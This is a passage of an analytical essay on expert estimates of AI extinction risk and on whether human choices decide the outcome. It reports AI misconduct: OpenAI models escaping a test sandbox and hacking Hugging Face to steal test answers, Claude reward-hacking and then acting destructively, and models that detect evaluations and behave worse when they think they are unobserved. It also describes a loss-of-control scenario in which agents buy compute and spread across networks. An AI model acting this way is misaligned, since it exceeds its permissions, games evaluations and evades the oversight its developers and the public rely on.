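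Also that month, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high." He was speaking in one of a series of videos recorded by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. A Reuters report on the videos, published by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no time limit for his estimate. In another video, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead."

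According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and in that case "most people could die." This doesn't tell us how likely he thinks anyone is to build it that way. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure," according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

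Coxon's post drew a far larger public reaction than earlier warnings, but its arguments were mostly familiar. Fortune (2026) reports that it received more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 received 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 received about one million. The hundredfold increase within seven months shows how much the audience had changed, but it isn't evidence of a similar rise in experts' concern.

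### Comparing individual estimates

Well-known people have given estimates of the risk that range from negligible to nearly certain, often for different outcomes. The table combines figures from Scribner, Axios and the reports above with one from EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Where an estimate's date is unclear, the table gives the date Scribner cited it.

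| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Cited September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined | None given |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction | None given |
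| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None given |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Cited September 2026 | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined | None given |

Estimates that look alike can differ considerably once the time limit is included. Andrew Doyle writes that Hinton, after leaving Google in 2023, put the chance of extinction at roughly 10 to 20% within thirty years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 3.5 to 7% in any ten years, making Hubinger's "more than 10%" within ten years more pessimistic. But Hinton may expect most of the danger to come early or late.

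Amodei's figure is the hardest to interpret. His 25% is an estimate of the chance that things go really badly, which could happen without everyone dying. He has since sounded more reassuring. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 whether he believed AI could kill all humans, he did not answer directly, and described the chance of things going wrong as "not all that high". This account comes from a critic, Nate Soares, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may not regard 25% as high. But his answer also fits Coxon's complaint that executives soften their language in the press and express more fear in private.

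Several of these figures are close to 10%, but this apparent agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the figures are not independent measurements. Axios notes that, inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. These people also read one another's estimates and, like the survey respondents, favour round numbers.

Asked about a future in which AI kills everyone, Turner said, "It depends on what we do next," and proposed slowing the largest training runs. His one-in-three estimate is therefore partly a forecast of what people will choose to do.

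### Those who think extinction very unlikely

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says that any estimate is a wild guess. His comparison with nuclear war doesn't give a number either, since it depends on how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. He has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He thinks humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status and resources, and that engineers have no need to build it into a machine. He also doubts that today's language models are a path to human-level intelligence.

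The usual reply is that instrumental convergence could lead a machine to seek power without any desire to dominate. LeCun could answer that designers can choose goals and limits that prevent this. The disagreement is then about whether designers can do so reliably, and Hubinger and Marks, who research this question, say they don't yet know how. That is a reason not to be complacent, but it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

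The Next Web reports that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they don't expect the leap in capability that the warnings describe. Recent progress has made this view harder to maintain but has not refuted it, because a system could be brilliant at mathematics and programming and still be unable to defeat humanity.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Marks cites incidents like this as evidence that developers can't make AI behave as they would like. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that some computer security specialists also consider the incidents serious, but think they call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Both views seem reasonable, since the models did something nobody had asked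 them to do, but Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

This kind of evidence underrepresents sceptics, so the surveys are a much better guide to opinion across the field. People who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% are unlikely to resign from a well-paid job to say so, and hardly anyone would share the announcement if they did. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, similarly complains that some of the most extreme views of the risk were the ones that reached the general public. Most of the estimates in the table are at least 10%, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5% and the median superforecaster in 2022 said 0.38%.

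The usual argument for listening to company researchers anyway is that they know things outsiders don't. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless not to take them seriously, since they see unreleased models. That access is a good reason to trust them about how fast AI is improving, but a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, which depends on systems that don't exist yet and on how governments and companies respond.

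### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. A technology powerful enough to destroy the world might attract investors, and fear of it could lead governments to impose rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The timing of Hubinger's post invited suspicion because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in November it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

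This motive could easily influence how companies present themselves, but it is a poor explanation of the September warnings. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain if fear made all AI companies look more valuable, but he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly as well. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for the central safety problem, which would be a strange way to promote the company. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Nor did the warnings win over the writer Cal Newport, who titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

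The marketing theory also does not easily explain warnings from people who have little to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio is a university professor. Turing and Wiener worried about machines escaping human control long before there were AI companies. Sceptics can have commercial motives too, since a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits when its scientists call the danger remote.

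SiliconANGLE reported that the investor Azeem Azhar had written that if Anthropic was honest, the risk had "better appear" in the document it files for investors before selling shares. Later that month, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The company seems to have passed Azhar's test, but the test is fairly easy. Firms that sell shares routinely list every danger they can think of, because investors may sue over any they leave out.

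Whether people act on their own warnings is a harder test of whether they believe them. If researchers think their work has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, why do they keep going? Marks blames commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first. Someone who holds that belief can be sincere about the danger and still continue the work. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how far the problem is one of coordination, and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down." Soares accepts that the companies may face a real dilemma, but argues that anyone who takes it on themselves to build superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that create that dilemma.

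What people risk or give up to issue a warning helps to show whether they are sincere. Coxon gave up his job and his unvested shares. Hubinger and Marks criticised the state of their own field while still employed in it. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* carried less risk, especially at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several founders had signed and the request was addressed to the government. A professor who signed the statement against Anthropic probably risked even less. But personal sacrifice is only evidence that people believe their own warnings. People have given up careers and fortunes for predictions that turned out to be wrong, so even if we accept that Coxon is sincere, we still have to examine his reasons.

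### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, an objection that applies to public warnings as well as surveys. Such talk can also make AI companies look like guardians of humanity's future rather than businesses that should answer for their products. The objection could be right even if every warning is sincere and the risk of extinction is real, because governments have limited time for both problems.

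CAIS answered in its 2023 press release that addressing the harms people already experience is crucial, and that governments can also prepare for future dangers. Doing both is plainly possible in principle, and the limited evidence on whether it happens in practice is somewhat reassuring. In the University College London survey, conducted a year after the 2023 statement, few AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Axios reports that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

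Politicians may be easier to distract than researchers or voters. Within days of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers." Time senators spend on superintelligence leaves less for biased hiring software, unless the publicity persuades them to spend more time on AI overall. Counting the hearings and bills on each subject before and after September 2026 would help show which happened.

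## The argument that human choices decide the outcome

Many people who reject Alex Turner's one-in-three estimate would agree with him that the outcome depends on what people do next. The idea sounds obvious, but it rests on an argument with three premises, and people dispute all of them:

1. What is technically possible leaves both good and disastrous outcomes open.
2. Which outcome follows depends on what people build, release, limit and supervise.
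3. Those decisions turn on conflicting values as well as on facts.

If all three are true, the outcome depends at least partly on how people settle their conflicts of value. This is the dependence claim.

If superintelligence were bound to kill everyone, or if no machine could ever do so, the technology alone would determine the outcome. Even if both outcomes were possible, competition might force every developer to behave the same way, whatever its staff preferred. And if everyone wanted the same thing and disasters came only from mistakes, better engineering would matter more than ethics.

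### Who makes the argument

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition of an evidence review to which 96 experts contributed, states the argument most plainly: "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future." A wide range of futures seems possible to the experts, including very good and very bad ones. They worry that this uncertainty makes people fatalistic, but argue that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which future we get.

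Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't by itself show that human choices affect it. A patient waiting for a biopsy result doesn't know whether her tumour is malignant, but nothing she does that week will change the answer. To show that the outcome depends on human choices, the experts need evidence that different decisions would lead to different results. They offer some when they point out that the speed of AI progress may depend on how governments regulate it, as well as on technical factors.

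Some of these experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. So people can agree that the outcome depends on human choices while disagreeing widely about the risk.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, similar to the one that divided researchers over red lines. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The choice between these risks depends partly on values.

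Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the argument in moral terms in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species" and writes that humanity's survival "will depend on our character and our determination." He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

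Amodei also explains why decisions about AI involve conflicting values. Building AI carefully takes time, but he thinks democracies also need to stay ahead of authoritarian states. The AI tools that could help them stay ahead might also be used against their own citizens. Terrorists with AI might kill millions, but an overreaction to that danger could produce a surveillance state. People who agree on all of this could still want different laws, depending on whether they fear tyranny more than a plague released by terrorists.

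Pope Leo XIV also stresses human responsibility. His first encyclical, a formal teaching letter called *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In an address to AI scientists on October 30, he said that giving AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. According to the Catholic World News report *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he thinks many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing.

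If the pope is right, the main problem is that people fail to act on values they share, which is a somewhat different diagnosis from Amodei's. The pope may be right about general principles, since hardly anyone objects to the general idea of human oversight of weapons. People disagree more about how much oversight to require, what to give up for it, and whether it should apply when an enemy has none.

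### Alignment with and without restraint

One way to test the argument is to compare the outcomes with and without a solution to alignment, and with and without restraint. Here alignment counts as solved only if it works reliably for very capable systems. Restraint means setting and enforcing limits on which systems people build, who can use them and which decisions people hand over to them.

| | People exercise restraint | People do not exercise restraint |
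|---|---|---|
| **Alignment solved** | The safest case. AI does what its users intend, and limits on access and power make misuse harder. Accidents and bad limits can still do harm. | AI obeys, but it may obey a terrorist or a dictator. People may also hand over so much that they gradually lose control of their future. |
| **Alignment not solved** | People survive without the most powerful systems and miss some of their benefits. They are safe only while the limits hold. | Loss of control, possibly followed by extinction. People escape only if the systems turn out to be harmless or too weak. |

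Senior people at the companies place the present situation in the bottom row. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both Pachocki and his colleague Dean Ball, who said that in a loss of control, AI agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resembled "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies."

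People may not know which row they are in. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from his own company, recognised some safety evaluations as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it acted as if nobody were evaluating it, it behaved worse. A developer might therefore wrongly believe that alignment was solved and relax its limits. This risk gives even people who are optimistic about the technical problem a good reason for restraint.

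The table could make the argument look stronger than it is. "Restraint" has to mean particular measures, such as a limit on the size of training runs, which might or might not work. If it meant whatever prevents disaster, the left-hand column would be safe by definition, and the claim that the outcome depends on our choices would be empty. The table also contains no probabilities, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million in all four cases could accept every description in it and still deny that our choices make much difference to whether humanity survives.

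### Disaster with obedient AI

Even perfectly obedient AI could lead to disaster. Amodei compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. If they all follow instructions, they are "a country of mercenaries." A terrorist might hire some of them, and a dictator or a company might own them all.

Alignment would help someone trying to seize power. Dictators have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, but a properly aligned robot army would obey its owner. Solving the technical problem of alignment could therefore make this danger worse, unless people also decided who may give the orders and which orders the systems must reject.

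Misuse easily fits the claim that human choices decide the outcome, because somebody chooses to do it, but permanent disempowerment might come about without anybody choosing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, without any openly hostile machine.

They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition rewards those who replace people with it. The institutions survive but have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep it in others. For example, people with less money have less political influence.

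Suppose the companies in some country replace most of their staff with AI. Wages collapse, so the government loses most of its income tax revenue and depends on taxes from a few very profitable AI companies. A minister has to choose between a rule those companies want and a benefit that unemployed voters want. The voters can still remove her at the next election, but the companies pay for the state and run much of it. After twenty years of such decisions, elections might have very little effect. Amodei has the same worry, and writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole.

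*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path to its end, where people have been pushed out of paid work and cannot afford what they need to survive. It classifies the process as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. This makes prevention difficult because governments have no particular act to forbid. Much of the protection would have to come later, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

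The weakest part of these scenarios is their assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power, which *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises. Millions of people who lost their jobs would probably vote, strike or riot long before they lost the ability to do so, and the resulting crisis could cut off the investment that AI development needs. This makes gradual disempowerment less likely, but only because people would resist it, and they could resist too late or attack the wrong target.

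No one in the example decided to disempower humanity. A manager who replaces her staff may only be trying to keep the company alive, and if she refused, a competitor would probably take her customers. Because her own restraint would achieve little, Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and more research. The choice that matters here is a collective one, and never discussing it is in effect a decision to let the process continue.

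### Are good choices enough?

The claim that the outcome depends on human choices has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that good choices are enough to keep AI from destroying humanity. The weak reading is that humanity needs good choices to be safe, but might make them and still fail.

The strong reading is hard to defend. A company or a country could do everything right and still be harmed by what somebody else builds. Even if every developer took great care, alignment might prove harder than it looked, and they might find out too late. The one exception is the choice never to build dangerous AI, which would certainly be enough to keep AI from destroying humanity. But everyone able to build it would have to make that choice and keep to it for as long as the danger lasted.

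The weak reading is more plausible, but it could also be false. If alignment turned out to be easy and nobody with access to powerful AI wanted a massacre, people might choose recklessly and survive, just as drunk drivers usually get home. Those drivers were still in much more danger than they needed to be. Similarly, the most defensible version of the dependence claim is that people's choices greatly change the probability of disaster. Whether we should accept it depends on how well it withstands the main objections.

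### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers train an AI system until it performs well rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives developers very little control over what the system ends up pursuing. They argue that a system far more capable than people, with even slightly different aims, would take the resources people need to live, and that no one could learn from the failure and try again.

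On this view, it doesn't matter how careful or well-intentioned the builder is. Most of the choices people argue about would therefore make no difference, but the choice not to build superintelligence still could, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make that choice through an international agreement. They therefore accept that the outcome depends on human choices, though almost entirely on this one. To reject that claim altogether, they would also have to think that somebody was certain to build superintelligence whatever anyone did.

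Amodei agrees with them that training an AI system is closer to growing something than to building it, and that gaining power would help with many goals. But he objects that people who think disaster is inevitable treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. He thinks they assume that a system will pursue one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

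One of his examples could support either side. Researchers told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then started behaving destructively in other ways, as if it had taken on the character of a bad person. The researchers stopped this wider bad behaviour by instead telling the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the training environments.

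This is evidence that people can sometimes correct a misaligned system with simple, existing methods. But the researchers had to discover the problem first, and they could correct it because the model was not yet capable of stopping them. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the first system that could stop people from correcting it. Amodei has since added support to their argument by acknowledging that researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

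Amodei seems right that nobody has shown that disaster is certain, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't need certainty to make a good case for stopping. Many people would refuse to let anyone build a machine with even a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

### Does competition leave a choice?

In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." He thought powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. If one company didn't build it, he wrote, others would do so nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. According to Axios, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

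This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends it in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that whether people seem to control technology depends partly on the scale considered. People's decisions obviously matter in a single laboratory or parliament, but over many decades and countries, military and economic competition favours societies that adopt powerful technologies. The general direction of technology can then be hard to change, even if nobody wanted it.

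Japan's history illustrates the mechanism. Its rulers chose to strictly limit contact with Europe for more than two centuries, and that choice had real effects. But after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had to modernise its industry and army or risk domination by countries that already had. It modernised within a few decades.

But Dafoe's account also suggests when competition should leave more room for choice. It constrains people when refusing a technology is costly and their rivals gain by adopting it. An agreement that each side can check would change those conditions. So might a shared belief that the technology is lethal, because there is no advantage in being the first to build something that kills its builder. Guns helped the countries that had them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would help nobody, and countries would be racing only because they had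 misunderstood what they were racing towards. (Formal models of racing try to work out how much such beliefs matter.)

Amodei's position has also moved. In January he already thought democracies could moderate the pace slightly by denying authoritarian states advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and using the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. By September, Olson reports, he was proposing that AI companies slow down their most advanced research. OpenAI paused part of its development of advanced models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. These examples show that competition doesn't determine every decision, but a partial pause by one company is weak evidence that a dozen companies and two rival governments could keep up a long one.

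Competition also gives AI companies a convenient excuse for not slowing down. Axios describes them urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, which is reasonable if no company can safely slow down alone. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, said that technology companies have long called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If every developer continues because the others will, each is partly responsible for the pressure on the rest.

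People can also lose a choice by taking too long to make it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in the same time AI could go from a toy to something beyond human ability.

Competition therefore weakens the claim that any one company's choices decide the outcome, but it has much less effect on the claim that the choices of a few governments and leading companies could together decide it.

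### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism, but they doubt that disaster is a serious prospect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't use "normal" to mean trivial.

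Much of their argument concerns speed. They argue that inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each happen on a different timescale. Even if methods improve quickly, they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In the future they think most likely, people and organisations keep control, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI.

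They restated their position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, but put more stress on how much has to change. They call for "dramatic institutional change" and want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing the risks. They also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence.

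They use medicine as an example of how institutions set the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. Patients will benefit sooner only if people find faster ways to test drugs, so in cases like this the effects of AI depend on human decisions.

The example applies less well to catastrophes. Somebody releasing an engineered virus doesn't have to wait for a regulator's approval as a hospital does, and neither does an AI agent copying itself onto other people's computers. Slow institutions should delay gradual disempowerment, which depends on companies and governments adopting AI, but they offer less protection against misuse or a sudden loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that attackers face obstacles too, such as obtaining materials and laboratory skills, and that resilience is meant for these dangers.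 Both points are fair, but then safety depends on how quickly defences improve compared with attacks, and the slow pace of ordinary adoption is less reassuring.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Results like this go out of date quickly. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", and Kapoor's team plans to repeat its tests with newer models.

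They call many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics technological determinists, because both groups assume that AI's capabilities will decide what happens to society. This charge is only half right about the critics. Someone who thinks superintelligence would overwhelm every institution is a determinist about what happens after people build it, but if she also campaigns for a pause, she believes people can decide whether to build it.

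Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan therefore accept most of the claim that the outcome depends on human choices, as it applies to jobs, health and inequality. They disagree with Amodei and Bengio mainly about whether human extinction is also at stake, and this affects what they would do now. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

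### Disasters that nobody would defend

Many possible failures have little to do with moral disagreement. Nobody at Anthropic intended a warning against cheating to make a model more destructive. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI decided that a test result justified hacking Hugging Face. A criminal might steal a powerful model through an unnoticed software flaw. People who agreed completely about values could still make mistakes like these, and with a capable enough system, one of them might be fatal.

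The usual reply is that people decide how hard to work at preventing mistakes. If a bridge collapses because of an engineer's arithmetic error, the error was not a moral choice, but his firm may have chosen to save money by skipping the second check. Similarly, a company that releases a model after two weeks of testing rather than two months has accepted a higher chance of missing something, and has done so on behalf of people who may get nothing in return.

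This reply is often correct, but it doesn't apply to every accident. Someone can always say afterwards that more caution would have prevented an accident, and if that always counts as an ethical failure, no accident could ever be evidence against the dependence claim. A better test, based on the definition of an ethical choice, is whether the people involved would have disagreed even with the facts settled. If OpenAI's staff had known exactly how the agents would get out, they would presumably all have wanted to close the gap, so the gap was an error. But suppose they had known only that there was a 1% chance of an escape, and that removing it would take three months. Some might have wanted to wait and others to go ahead, and that disagreement would have made the choice an ethical one.

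## Four ethical choices on which people disagree

People who disagree about whether to delay an AI system for more safety work may simply differ over how much risk is worth taking. People also disagree about who should have a say in such decisions, whose values an advanced AI should follow, and how many people should control one. The answers could make disaster more or less likely.

### How much risk to accept

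In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping the gap in an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but nobody would if the chance were one in a billion billion billion. So everyone accepts some risk, and people disagree about how much.

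Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Such a number has to cover all of AI development, because if every new model carried its own 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

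In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to work out how large a benefit would justify a given risk. In his simple model, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. Each year it raises average consumption (what people buy and use) by 10% but brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. When people switch it off, the risk ends and they keep their gains. Jones made up these rates to illustrate the trade-off.

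American estimates of the value of safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing life is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10%, so running it is worthwhile at first. In general, people should continue as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of annual consumption. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them, so this multiple rises. They should stop when it reaches 10, because 1% × 10 = 10%.

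How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which in this model also measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level:

- **Low risk aversion (a coefficient of 1).** Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* is about 55. Getting there takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. People should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.
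- **Higher risk aversion (a coefficient of 2).** The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

In the second case, well-being equals 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. That is why they have so little reason to gamble. The decision also depends on the size of the risk, and expert estimates of that differ by far more than a factor of two. If the annual risk were 2% rather than 1%, even people with low risk aversion should never switch the AI on, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

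Jones also considers an AI that poses a single risk at the start and might help people live longer. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible rewards.

| Risk aversion | 10% annual growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% annual growth and life expectancy doubled to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

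For people with a coefficient of 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does, because someone who already has everything money can buy may still want to live another hundred years.

Economists can measure risk aversion, but deciding to gamble with humanity as one person might gamble with her own life is an ethical choice. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would disagree and so would accept less risk. His model also implies that the poor should accept more risk than the rich, because they gain more from extra income, so no single limit would suit everyone.

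### Living people and future ones

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make human extinction a subject of serious study, surprised many readers by arguing for haste in building superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a major medical advance everyone now alive will die too.

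His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

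Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk, because people could wait for researchers to make the system safer. If the risk is 20% now and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait by his formula is about three years, which brings the risk down to about 10%. Another year of research would then remove only about two percentage points of risk, while 2.5% of people would die of other causes. The best wait differs in more elaborate versions of the model, but it is usually less than ten years. Very slow progress on safety is often a reason to launch sooner, because waiting then achieves little.

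The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for this purpose. A constant rate of 2.5% would give people 40 more years on average, but real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply in old age. The 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8% of the world's population per year. At a rate close to that, the best wait in the example would be seven or eight years rather than three, and the risk at launch would be below 4%. Bostrom's method can therefore justify a considerably longer wait than he calculated with 2.5%.

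Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He would develop the technology quickly and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before full use, because researchers learn most about safety once they can test the actual system. He accepts that haste suits the old, the sick and the poor better than others, because they have less to lose and may not live through a long delay. People who think seventy years is a full life have less to gain from superintelligence, but he thinks they underrate how good a long and healthy old age could be.

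The most important omission is future generations. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom did this deliberately. When critics complained after he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he replied that he wouldn't defend this as the correct view overall, only as one part of a more complex one.

Bostrom once estimated that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If they count as much as people alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 100 trillion lives in expectation, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. That would far outweigh the harm of a fifty-year delay, even though advanced AI would then come too late for many people living today. Bostrom argued in 2003 that this reasoning could justify very long delays.

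But counting future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones points out that if AI doubled lifespans, every later generation would benefit too. Someone who valued all future years equally should then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction, because a 50% chance of doubled lifespans is worth as much as the certainty of current ones. This assumes that nothing else would ever double lifespans. If ordinary medicine would do it within two centuries, rushing AI would gain only two centuries of longer lives, which is very little compared with the whole human future.

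People also disagree about whether it is a loss if someone never comes to exist. Häggström gives weight to future generations, but thinks arguments about them are unnecessary, since by 2030 AI might kill people who are already alive. He also thinks Bostrom puts life expectancy ahead of what people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that they would accept a 50% chance.

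The risk developers will accept could matter as much as the quality of their safety methods. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish developers who value their own survival should gamble even more. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer waiting for the risk to fall to 10% might use a better technique to launch a year earlier at the same risk.

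### Who must agree

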